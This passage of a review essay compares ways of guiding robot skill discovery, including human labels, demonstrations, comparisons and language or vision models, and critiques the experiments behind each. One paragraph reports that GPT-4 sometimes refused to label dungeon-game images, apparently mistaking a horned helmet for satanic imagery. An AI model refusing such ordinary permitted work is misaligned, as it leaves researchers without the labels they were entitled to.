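To imitate human error, the researchers assigned random labels to states in a band around the edge of the forbidden area. On Ant North, coverage fell from 1,333 to 1,185 with a band of width 0.5 and to 1,084 with a width of 1. On Ant Range, it hardly changed. People make most of their mistakes in borderline cases, but they also press the wrong key. The test includes no wrong labels in the middle of a safe area, where one would give COLLIE wrong information about every state for which it is the nearest example.

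Lengthening the segments from 20 steps to 60 made little difference, even though a single bad step then marks nearly a third of an episode as bad. Coverage with the longer segments was 1,328 on Ant North and 347 on Ant Range. Adding random noise to the robot's observations lowered the Ant Range score from 362 to 321, well within the variation between runs.

To test the latent space, the researchers replaced the time-based constraint on φ with Euclidean distance. Coverage fell from 1,333 to 658 on Ant North and from 216 to 104 on HalfCheetah Not-Flip. They conclude that semantic coherence is important. But the change also turns the underlying discovery method from METRA into something close to LSD. Without guidance, METRA scores 187 on Not-Flip and LSD scores 71. That gap is about the same as the one between the two guided versions, so METRA's better exploration could account for the whole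 drop on Not-Flip. METRA also covers considerably more ground than LSD on Ant North, where the Euclidean version's results varied widely between runs. A cleaner experiment would keep METRA's constraint and change only how COLLIE measures the distance to labelled states.

In the last test, people replaced the simulated teacher on Ant Range. They gave 40 labels in each of five runs, and average coverage was 361, compared with 362 with simulated labels. At the pace of the SRSD test, 40 labels would take about two minutes. The people worked from drawings of the robot's path and a description of the task, so they only had to check whether a line left a circle. To label limps and near-falls, they would need video, as with comparisons, and φ would have to represent posture before such labels could guide the robot.

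## Guidance from language and vision models

People can spot a limp or a near-fall on video, but watching takes time. A language or vision model can do some of this work because its training on text and images has linked words to the things they describe. A person only has to describe the desired behaviour in a sentence or two, and the model can score thousands of states against that description.

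An early example is ELLM (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), in which a language model reads a text description of the agent's situation and suggests sensible goals. The agent earns a reward when the description of its current state resembles one of these goals. ELLM helped agents complete more of the tasks in Crafter, a survival game, but Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENSEI* that it needs an environment described in text and an agent with ready-made high-level actions. A robot has neither, because it receives joint angles or pixels and has to control its own joints.

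### A rule written on request

FoG bridges this gap in two ways, depending on what the robot observes. If the state is a list of numbers, Yang and colleagues tell ChatGPT or Claude what each number means and ask for a short Python function. For HalfCheetah, they asked for a check on whether the robot had flipped over. The answer was a single threshold:

flipped if |body angle| > π/2, which is about 1.57 radians or 90 degrees

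For Ant, the prompt gave the robot's starting position as [0, 0] and requested a check for whether it was in the north. The resulting function tests whether the y-coordinate is above zero. With these functions as the guidance signal and a floor α of zero, the cheetah stopped rolling and the ant learned to go only north, while the ant trained with METRA went in every direction.

FoG queries the language model once, before training, so its guidance here is a fixed rule written by the model instead of a person. In Eureka, an earlier method, a language model writes a complete reward function and revises it over several rounds of training. FoG only needs a function that separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones, because METRA already rewards the robot for travelling.

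Someone should still read the code. The cheetah function printed in the paper returns 1 when the robot has flipped, the opposite of the weight FoG needs. It also takes the second number in the state as the body angle. That is correct for the standard 17-number HalfCheetah state, but Yang and colleagues used 18 numbers. If the extra number is the robot's horizontal position, which normally comes first, the second number is the height of the body and the function would almost never detect a flip. If used as printed, the function would produce no error message, but the robot would roll. The trained cheetah did stop rolling, so the researchers presumably used a corrected version.

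### Matching images to sentences

For camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives an image and a fitting caption similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. If E_s is the embedding of the current image, the score is

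f(s) = 1 if cos(E_s, E_wanted) > cos(E_s, E_unwanted), and α otherwise

For the camera-based cheetah, the two descriptions were "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "The simulated two-leg robot flips over". FoG flipped less than any other method that learned to travel, and a controller learned a later goal-reaching task faster with FoG's skills than with those of the other methods.

The formula assigns the score of whichever sentence describes the robot better, even when neither quite fits. A robot lying on its side, for example, is neither standing normally nor strictly flipping over. The user therefore has to think about the unwanted sentence as carefully as the wanted one.

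Places are harder to describe than postures, because the image doesn't directly show where the robot is. Yang and colleagues used the colour of the floor, which changes gradually from one side to the other. To keep the cheetah out of the area on the right, they described the wanted ground as "Green-Blue" and the unwanted ground as "Yellow-Orange". The cheetah strongly preferred the safe side, and a quadruped trained with a similar pair of colour descriptions avoided the forbidden corner. Safe state coverage was well above METRA's in both tests, though METRA+, which used an exact hand-written boundary, did better still.

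This works only because the colours of the simulated floor encode position. In a warehouse with a grey concrete floor, a forbidden aisle may look like a permitted one, so describing colours wouldn't distinguish them. But many real hazards are visible, and it might be easier to describe stairs or a puddle than to give their coordinates. Yang and colleagues didn't test such hazards.

Yang and colleagues' most unusual experiment used a humanoid and the words "twisted" (wanted) and "stretched" (unwanted). When they paired ten random skills from FoG with ten from METRA, ten human judges picked FoG's robot as the more twisted 90 per cent of the time, and it still moved in different directions. In another experiment, they held the humanoid upright from above and asked for a running posture. People preferred FoG's version 70 per cent of the time, a weaker result, especially since METRA's robot was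 wriggling in a squat. CLIP scores one frame at a time, so it can recognise a mid-stride pose but not speed or rhythm.

In the simulated kitchen, descriptions such as "robotic arm is twisted" guided the arm towards different areas, but Yang and colleagues found no way to make these skills useful for the kitchen tasks.

### When the score is wrong

CLIP makes mistakes, so Yang and colleagues measured how many FoG can tolerate. They reversed the score with probability b. The cheetah flipped more often as b rose, but its coverage stayed at 29 until b reached 0.5, when it fell slightly to 26.7.

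With α = 0, such errors give upright states an average reward weight of 1 − b and flipped states an average of b. If b is 0.1, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so over many steps the errors act like a floor of about 0.11. If b is 0.5, the averages are equal and the guidance disappears, but the distance reward still keeps the robot moving.

CLIP's real mistakes may be worse than random ones because they don't average out. As with DoDont's classifier, the robot can keep repeating any flip that CLIP wrongly scores as standing, and the test with random mistakes provides little evidence about this.

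Yang and colleagues also tried a graded score in place of the choice between 1 and α:

f(s) = e^(cos(E_s, E_wanted)) / (e^(cos(E_s, E_wanted)) + e^(cos(E_s, E_unwanted)))

The continuous score performed poorly, probably because it barely separates wanted from unwanted behaviour. Suppose an upright robot has a similarity of 0.25 to the wanted sentence and 0.23 to the unwanted one, and a flipped robot has the reverse. Their scores are 0.505 and 0.495, so the flipped robot receives 98 per cent as much reward as the upright one for the same progress, which is hardly different from METRA. With the same similarities, the binary score gives the upright robot full reward and the flipped robot none.

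Running CLIP on every image is slow, so FoG scores every second state and reuses that score for the next one. Training still takes about one and a half times as long as with METRA. Longer gaps between scores led to more flips, although gaps of 10 and 20 worked about equally well.

CLIP can also label demonstrations. For DoDont+, the relabelled version of DoDont mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues moved any frame that CLIP scored as unwanted from the do's to the don'ts, and any frame it scored as wanted from the don'ts to the do's. The cheetah trained with DoDont+ flipped in 50 per cent of episodes.

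The researchers attribute this to the wrong labels. But FoG relies on CLIP's outputs too, and its cheetah flipped much less, so CLIP's errors can't be the whole explanation. DoDont+ also keeps the weaknesses of DoDont's small, frozen classifier, whereas FoG applies CLIP, which had far broader training, to the states the robot reaches. With so few videos, it seems better to use the large model directly than to train a small one on its labels.

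### Rewarding changes of meaning

FoG sorts states into wanted and unwanted ones and leaves it to METRA to make the skills different. Rho, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, instead use a language model to define what counts as a difference. Their method is called LGSD. (RGSD, which uses motion recordings, is a later method with the same first author.) It measures the distance between two states as follows:

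1. A fixed program writes each state as text, such as a list of the robot's coordinates.
2. GPT-4 Turbo reads the text together with the user's prompt and writes a short description.
3. A second model turns each description into an embedding.
4. The distance d_lang(s,s′) is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

This distance replaces METRA's fixed bound of 1, so the constraint becomes

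‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ d_lang(s,s′) for neighbouring states

The reward is still (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, so the agent gains most from reaching states whose descriptions differ greatly from those of the states it passed on the way. Language distance can violate the triangle inequality, but as with CSD, this causes no problems. Rho and colleagues limit the number of queries by rounding the states and storing every answer for reuse.

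The prompt determines which differences between states count. If two states get the same description, the distance between them is zero and the agent gets no reward for moving from one to the other. To keep an ant in the north, the prompt specifies that the description should give the ant's coordinates if y is zero or more, and otherwise state only that the ant is in the southern area. The description stays the same as the ant moves around the south, so the ant gets no reward for doing so. Rho and colleagues trained four ants, each with a prompt for a different compass direction, and plotted 150 skills for each. Each ant kept to the half of the plane specified in its prompt.

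But the language model adds little in this experiment, because the user has already written the threshold into the prompt and the model only follows the instruction and copies out two numbers. The reward also depends on how the embeddings treat the model's sentences. A step within the north may change a single digit, while a step across the border changes the whole sentence and so may count as a larger distance. This could reward the ant for crossing the border, though the plotted ants didn't go south.

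The model's knowledge is more useful in an example where a robot arm learns to move only a banana and a can of meat, the two edible items among four objects. Without a language model, someone would have to list which objects are food. Rho and colleagues present this as a demonstration, with four sample skills from a single training run.

In the main test, a robot arm starts as far as possible from a cube, and the prompt sets up a two-stage curriculum. Until the cube moves, the prompted description gives only the distance between the arm and the cube. Only a change in that distance changes the description, which encourages the arm to approach. Once the cube has moved, the description gives the cube's position, and the arm is rewarded for pushing it far. Across 200 random skills, the arm moved the cube half a metre on average, five times as far as with the next-best method. LSD, CSD and METRA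 moved it less, and the two mutual-information methods didn't move it at all.

The comparison gives LGSD an advantage, because every other method received the full state with no indication that the cube mattered. In earlier work, LSD had done well with a robot arm when it was restricted to the object. A fairer test would have given METRA only the cube's position. Some of LGSD's lead, both here and on the later Ant tasks, probably comes from the user's prompt. Rho and colleagues attribute the Ant lead to LGSD's focus on the ant's position, whereas the other methods treat all 39 numbers in the state alike.

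After training, LGSD can also accept instructions in words. An extra network learns to predict the code z from the description of a state the skill reached. Given a sentence such as "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]", the network outputs a code. Using these codes, the arm pushed the cube to six such positions without further training.

LGSD rewards an agent for changes of meaning, which can encourage unsafe behaviour. "The robot has fallen over" means something very different from "the robot is standing", so the agent can earn reward by falling unless the prompt leaves posture out. FoG would instead give the fallen robot a low weight. In Rho and colleagues' later Ant tasks, an ordinary written rule guarded against rolling by ending the episode when the robot's body dropped below 0.31 metres.

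LGSD also needs exact state information, since its first step turns coordinates into text. A simulator supplies the coordinates, but a robot with only a camera can't locate a cube to the nearest centimetre. Rho and colleagues suggest vision-language models as a remedy.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses video to measure how much skills differ in meaning, but only after training. Gemini 3.6 Flash captions a clip of each skill, and the score is the average embedding distance between pairs of captions. If a clip shows no recognisable behaviour, every pair that includes it counts as zero. With five skills there are ten pairs, so one meaningless skill sets four of them to zero. If the other six average 0.3, the score is 0.18. This rule keeps random twitching from raising the score, but a recognisable fall would still raise it.

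### Why the model's score isn't enough

Yang and colleagues tried the simpler approach of training the robot on CLIP's score alone, with a single skill, no distance reward and the graded version of the score. The robot settled into fixed postures and hardly moved. They blame noise, because the scores fluctuated a great deal within an episode even when the overall trend was right.

Noise may matter less than two other problems with the CLIP score. CLIP scores single frames, so a robot can keep a high score by holding a good pose without going anywhere. In the no-flipping test, the desired behavior was described as "running normally", but a still image can't show whether the robot is running or frozen mid-stride. The graded score also varies so little that the robot may have had almost nothing to learn from.

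Sancaktar and colleagues found a clearer case of the same problem with their method, SENSEI. It uses a vision-language model to guide exploration without a task reward, though it doesn't learn separate skills with codes. First, an existing exploration method called Plan2Explore collects images by seeking out situations whose outcomes it can't yet predict. GPT-4 then chooses the more interesting image from each of many pairs. A reward model learns from these choices, as it would from human comparisons.

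The agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and uses it to estimate both how interesting a state is and how uncertain its own predictions are. In the main experiment with a robot arm, the reward was

interest, if the state is below the 75th percentile of interest

0.1 × interest + uncertainty, otherwise

The agent therefore first heads for something interesting, such as a drawer, and then tries out actions there whose results it can't predict.

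In two dungeon puzzles, SENSEI picked up keys and opened locks more often than Plan2Explore, and its world model helped a later agent learn the puzzles faster. Plan2Explore mostly stretched out the arm, while SENSEI moved more of the objects on the desk. The puzzle results come from ten runs and the arm results from three.

When Sancaktar and colleagues removed the uncertainty term, the agent often found the key and carried it to the chest, then stayed there without opening it. Standing next to the chest with the key was already interesting, and opening the chest would have ended the episode and the reward. The arm also kept to the nearby buttons, drawer and block. Both experiments show why FoG multiplies a distance reward instead of replacing it.

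SENSEI steers the agent towards useful behaviour but does not steer it away from danger. Its prompt lists pushing an object around as interesting, which would include sweeping a glass off the desk.

### Misread images and changed wording

Sancaktar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 made the same choices when shown 200,000 pairs of robot images from two cameras. The choices matched for 69.7 per cent of the pairs. One camera's images went to GPT-4 Turbo and the other's to GPT-4o, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models rather than the viewing angle. The pairs may also have been easier to judge than usual, because a hand-written rule had already selected them for contrast between interesting and uninteresting behaviour. That rule is also human guidance, which the basic description of the method omits.

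The researchers kept only the matching pairs. Compared with labels from the first camera alone, this led to more contact with the drawer, which the second camera shows more clearly, but less with the ball and blocks. When a hand-written rule made all the choices, the robot handled objects more than with either set of GPT-4 labels, so GPT-4's errors did affect what the robot learned. At the prices in the paper, labelling both sets of images cost about $1,200.

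Some of GPT-4's errors in the dungeon game were harder to foresee. It sometimes refused to answer, and the researchers suspect that it took the character's horned helmet for satanic imagery, so they replaced the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. It also confused the entrance staircase with the exit, so they removed the entrance from the images. Such changes are easy to make in a game but would be harder in a setting like a kitchen.

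SENSEI did not depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. The original prompt listed what the researchers considered interesting. When GPT-4 instead wrote its own description of the scene and of what would be worth exploring, the robot handled the objects about as often. Yang and colleagues report no similar test for FoG. Changing a word in either of FoG's two sentences could change which one is closer to an image. A user could check for this before training by scoring a few dozen images with several wordings.

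These tests used GPT-4 models from spring 2024 and an even older version of CLIP, so a current model would probably misread fewer images. It is also unclear how a model's judgement compares with a person's when that person watches the robot learn. In their main experiments, Luan and colleagues compared COLLIE with versions of DoDont and DDG but not with FoG or LGSD, so those experiments don't show whether 40 human labels guide a robot better than two sentences and CLIP.

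## What each source of guidance costs and how far it can be relied on

A person can write FoG's two sentences in a minute and give COLLIE its 40 labels in about two minutes. These times exclude computation and the work of preparing an environment in which the guidance can succeed. The sources also differ in when a person has to contribute and whether anyone can correct a mistake before training ends.

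| Source | What a person supplies | When | Amount in experiments | Expertise | Correction during training | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | limits, boundaries, an acceptable risk | before | five rules in SASD | engineering, knowledge of the hazards | none in the published methods | dangers the author didn't foresee |
| Demonstrations | recordings of good and sometimes bad behaviour | before | 8 videos in DoDont's smaller tests, 29 hours in FB-CPR | access to a body that already moves well | none in DoDont, whose classifier is frozen | wrong scores for states unlike the recordings |
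| Comparisons | choices between two clips | early in training | 1,280 to 2,800 in HaSD | ability to see which clip is better | until the questions stop | a poor reward model when answers are few |
| Labels | a name or grade for one clip | during training | 1,400 in SRSD, 40 in COLLIE | a fixed standard | early in SRSD, almost to the end in COLLIE | wrong guesses far from any label |
| Language and vision models | a description of good and bad behaviour | before | two sentences in FoG | careful wording, ability to check generated code | none in FoG | misread images, or behaviour a still image can't show |

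### Time, computing and preparation

COLLIE's 40 labels come in eight sessions of five, spread over most of the training run. Yang and colleagues report that their runs took up to 24 hours each on data-centre graphics processors. If a COLLIE run takes about as long, someone has to be available all day to answer questions for 15 seconds every two or three hours. HaSD's comparisons take far longer in total, but they all fall in the first 14 per cent of training.

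Settings are rarely right the first time, and repeating a run takes more human effort with some sources than with others. Trying four values of FoG's floor α, with three runs each, could take 288 processor-hours but no further human effort. Hussonnois and colleagues consider a similar search over HaSD's guidance weight impractical because each trial would require new comparisons, and they designed α-HaSD partly to avoid this. COLLIE's labels belong to particular states, and the program recalculates where those states lie in the latent space, so a user could presumably reuse the labels in a second run. However, Luan and colleagues collected 40 new labels for each of the five runs in their test with people.

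The guidance itself takes little computation unless a large model scores the images. Most of DoDont's computation happens earlier, in training the expert robots shown in its videos.

Preparing the environment requires an understanding of skill discovery that labelling clips doesn't, and label counts leave this expertise out. Luan and colleagues' camera-based tests, like those of METRA and FoG, rely on a coloured floor. A real warehouse would need floor markings or a positioning system instead. HaSD had to hide the hazard sensors from φ, and FoG had to hang a humanoid from an anchor to keep it upright.

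### The closest thing to a common test

Luan and colleagues compared seven methods in ten simulated settings, with five training runs each. Three methods (DIAYN, LSD and METRA) had no guidance, and three (COLLIE and adapted versions of DoDont and DDG) had guidance from a simulated teacher. The seventh, the oracle, had a perfect hand-written signal and served as a reference. Nine settings restrict where the robot may go, and two of those also reward it for heading north. The tenth, HalfCheetah Not-Flip, concerns posture.

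The table gives safe state coverage for six of the settings, with the safe state ratio in brackets.

| Setting | METRA | DoDont, retrained | COLLIE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant North | −1,426 (20.4%) | 1,307 (93.4%) | 1,333 (96.9%) | 1,381 (92.6%) |
| Ant Range | −1,247 (23.9%) | −428 (36.7%) | 362 (80.9%) | 621 (94.3%) |
| Ant Hole | 1,179 (74.7%) | 1,132 (83.2%) | 1,149 (90.6%) | 1,296 (98.9%) |
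| HalfCheetah Right | −8 (48.0%) | 83 (86.7%) | 102 (98.7%) | 98 (99.0%) |
| Quadruped North | −201 (21.1%) | 115 (76.0%) | 128 (87.6%) | 113 (79.8%) |
| Humanoid Hole | 22 (82.3%) | 76 (84.2%) | 81 (90.5%) | 75 (91.2%) |

COLLIE's coverage is higher than DoDont's in all six comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of this happening. But the lead is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on Ant Range and HalfCheetah Right, and on Ant North the two methods are nearly equal.

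The gap is by far the largest in Ant Range, where the permitted area is a circle. Solving for the cell counts gives about 470 safe and 110 unsafe for COLLIE, and 590 safe and 1,020 unsafe for DoDont. DoDont's robots explored more of the circle than COLLIE's, but they also explored an even larger area outside it. Even the oracle's robots reached only about half of the circle's 1,257 cells.

Luan and colleagues compared COLLIE with DoDont but withheld DoDont's usual expert videos, because they wanted to test guidance when no such data exist. Instead, at intervals they took two trajectories from the agent's own experience and retrained DoDont's classifier on everything collected so far. They attribute DoDont's weaker results to the instability of a network trained on little data. But two whole Ant trajectories contain 400 states, while five of COLLIE's segments contain 100, so DoDont's data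 may have lacked variety more than quantity.

Labelling may also have put it at a disadvantage. The original DoDont gives every pair of frames the label of the whole video. If the retrained version did the same, its labels would be especially inaccurate on Ant Range, because a robot that travels far in any direction leaves the circle, and its whole run would count as bad from the first step. On Ant North, whole-run labels would be accurate for a robot that heads north, because it stays within the permitted wedge throughout.

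Part of COLLIE's lead also comes from how it selects segments for labelling. With randomly chosen segments, its coverage on Ant Range was only 41. Segment selection accounts for about 320 of the 790 points between COLLIE and DoDont, and DoDont might also have improved with better-chosen examples. The comparison therefore shows that COLLIE works better with sparse labels on an agent's own behaviour, but not that 40 labels are better than eight expert videos. It includes no method that learns from comparisons or uses a foundation model.

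On Ant Hole, unguided METRA has slightly higher coverage than COLLIE, visiting roughly 500 more safe cells and 470 more unsafe ones. COLLIE is therefore better if the penalty for entering an unsafe cell is more than about 6 per cent larger than the penalty for missing a safe one, and most robot owners would set it at least that high.

COLLIE's average coverage is higher than the oracle's in three of the six settings above and on Not-Flip, although Luan and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound. Most of these differences could be due to chance. The difference in safe state ratio on Ant North seems less likely to be, and COLLIE's cautious labels may explain it. They give COLLIE a safety margin around the hazard, while the oracle's signal changes exactly at the border. An accurate description of the hazard may therefore not be the best signal to train on.

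The oracle's safe state ratio of only 37 per cent in Safety-Gym is weak evidence that good guidance isn't sufficient. The published averages imply that the oracle, LSD and DIAYN each visited almost exactly 80 cells there, although DIAYN hardly moves in the Ant settings. Such similar totals from such different methods suggest that something in the environment or the measurement limits the count.

Luan and colleagues also trained a controller to reach goals with the skills learned on Not-Flip, deducting 20 points whenever the cheetah flipped. COLLIE's skills scored 45 on average (standard deviation 16), the oracle's 47 (33) and DoDont's 30 (38). With this much variation, five runs are too few to establish that COLLIE's skills are better than DoDont's for this task.

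### Calling a hazard safe, or safe ground bad

Coverage depends on both the quality of the guidance and the robot's ability to follow it. To judge the guidance alone, one can count how often it labels a hazard safe (a false-safe error) and how often it labels safe ground unsafe (a false-unsafe error). Robot navigation researchers already report the two rates separately. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested networks that predict from which states a robot can stay safe. One network, trained without supervision, classified every state as unsafe on three systems, including a cart that balances a pole. It therefore made no false-safe errors there, but its predictions were useless. On a simulated landing rocket, more than half of the states it classified as safe led to a violation.

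That work doesn't rank methods whose predicted safe set is empty. A similar convention in skill discovery would exclude DIAYN's perfect safe state ratio on Ant Hole, which it achieved by staying near the start. Researchers could also report both error rates for a guidance signal such as COLLIE's with almost no extra work, because the simulator can identify which states are safe.

Later feedback can reveal a false-safe error. The agent earns full reward for travelling through the hazard, so its stored experience comes to include visits there. A person can label a segment from one of these visits if the program selects it and the danger is visible. But the correction comes after the harm. COLLIE's sessions on Ant are 1,000 rounds apart, and the robot completes 8,000 episodes in between. A mistake that arises after the last session stays until the end of training. DoDont and FoG collect no feedback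 during training, so a person who notices the problem has to stop the run and start again.

A false-unsafe error tends to go undetected because the agent has little reason to enter the area, so it produces few new segments that could show the area to be harmless. COLLIE is partly protected because it draws its questions from stored experience, which may still include visits from the unguided phase. A small positive minimum on the weight also helps, since the agent then gets some reward for going there.

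The effect of a false alarm, where the guidance wrongly marks safe ground as bad, depends on the shape of that ground. With a multiplied weight, a robot will cross a thin strip of it, just as it will cross a thin hazard. But it would walk around a large area, leaving both that harmless area and the ground behind it unexplored.

Which error is more likely also depends on how a method treats unfamiliar states. DoDont's classifier and COLLIE's formula can both give a high score to a state unlike anything in their data. SafeQIL, a method for learning safe behaviour from demonstrations, instead lowers the estimated value of states that the demonstrations don't cover. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), this reduced safety costs in four Safety-Gymnasium tasks compared with methods that try to infer the constraint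 explicitly, but SafeQIL earned less reward in tasks with a lot of interaction. It can also still be too cautious or too bold where demonstrations are sparse. Such pessimism would be a bigger drawback in skill discovery, which aims to reach unfamiliar states.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) infers a hidden constraint from examples of safe behaviour alone. On five simulated tasks, its method reduced average violations by between 35 and 97 per cent compared with an earlier method, but didn't eliminate them.

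A policy can also break a limit that every one of its examples respects. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two robot-control models on demonstrations and tested them on four manipulation tasks, with position limits set at the exact extremes of the training data. On average, one model stayed within the limits on 51 per cent of steps and the other on 23 per cent, though many of these violations may have been tiny and harmless. Still, a skill-discovery agent rewarded for travelling far has more incentive to leave the range of its examples than a policy trained to copy them.

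### Harm before the guidance takes effect

Measures of the final skills don't cover what the robot did while learning them. On Ant, COLLIE's warm-up lasts 2,000 rounds, or 16,000 episodes. At URSA's rate of 20 decisions per second, a physical robot would spend 44 hours exploring without any human signal. If one episode in a thousand destroyed the robot, about 16 robots would be lost before anyone gave the first label. HaSD also has an unguided phase, but it is much shorter, at 750 episodes for the robots in Hazard-Room.

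Methods that learn from feedback can't skip this phase. An untrained robot does little worth judging, and a person can't label a fall into a hole until the robot has fallen into one. So feedback shapes the final skills more than it protects the robot during training.

Hussonnois et al. argue that people should guide the agent while it learns, because guidance fixed in advance can't adapt to unforeseen situations. This is a good reason to expect better final skills, but people still correct the agent only after the first accident. The paper's method also keeps its list of relevant behaviours fixed throughout discovery, so a person can't add a label for a danger that appears later.

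Accidents in simulation do no real damage, so the unguided phase is harmless there. But whoever builds a simulator usually knows where the hazards are and could write a rule using their coordinates. In Yang and colleagues' tests with forbidden areas, an exact rule like this did better than every other source of guidance. Labels and comparisons should be most useful for qualities that are hard to write as a rule, such as a smooth gait, yet nine of COLLIE's ten settings are about location.

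A rule or a sentence can affect the reward from the first step because no examples have to be collected first. But an untrained robot can still enter a hazard by accident, whatever the reward there. SASD was given its rules from the start, yet its safety critic still had to learn from violations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that training under a cost limit doesn't guarantee that any particular run will be safe, and that approximation or sampling errors can push even the expected cost over the limit.

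Preventing the first violation requires overriding the agent's actions. A program called a shield can do this by checking each action before the robot carries it out and blocking the unsafe ones. It can work during and after training, but *Physical AI* notes that a shield's guarantees hold only if its simplified model of the world is accurate enough, which is hard to achieve when a robot handles objects. A human operator can also take over in difficult moments, and the robot can learn from those interventions. This gives no formal guarantee, and someone would have to watch throughout training.

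The safe guide used by Yang, Simão and colleagues must first train in a laboratory or simulator, and they propose ways to measure how much such prior knowledge helps. The safety jump-start is how much closer to the safety limit an agent with prior knowledge starts than one that learns from scratch. The time to safety compares how many interactions the two agents need before their expected cost falls below the limit. Skill discovery researchers could report similar figures, since their simulators can count violations during training as easily as afterwards.

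### How strong the evidence is

In most tests of comparisons and labels, a simulated teacher applies the same rule that later scores the skills. These tests show whether a method can learn a known rule from limited answers, but they show much less about how it would work with people whose standards shift, or who notice a danger only after seeing it. The few tests with real people used drawings of the robot's path, and in HaSD and SRSD the researchers themselves gave the answers. Hussonnois and colleagues say that an inaccurate reward model is a greater problem in skill discovery than in ordinary preference learning, because training is long and the range of possible behaviour is large. They leave open when to ask questions and which ones to ask.

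The published tests of HaSD, SRSD, COLLIE and FoG were all in simulation. Evidence from physical robots comes from methods that use written rules or recordings, such as URSA and BFM-Zero, and those experiments don't compare sources of guidance either. Training runs are also few, usually three in FoG's experiments and five in COLLIE's. That is enough to detect a gap as large as the one on Ant Range, but not to rank methods whose averages lie within one standard deviation of each other.

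Results also depend on who runs the experiment. Yang and colleagues used METRA's official code, while Luan and colleagues used a version from a different project, so their figures for METRA may not be directly comparable. DoDont did well in its designers' tests but worse in both later comparisons, each of which removed something it had relied on. Yang and colleagues gave its policy only camera images, and Luan and colleagues gave it no expert videos. Both choices were reasonable given what the researchers wanted to test, but they leave DoDont without an outside test in the conditions it was designed for.

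No independent group appears to have published a replication of COLLIE's comparison, or a broader comparison, between June and early October 2026. Luan and colleagues presented the method only this year and have released their code, so other groups could repeat the tests and include FoG or HaSD.
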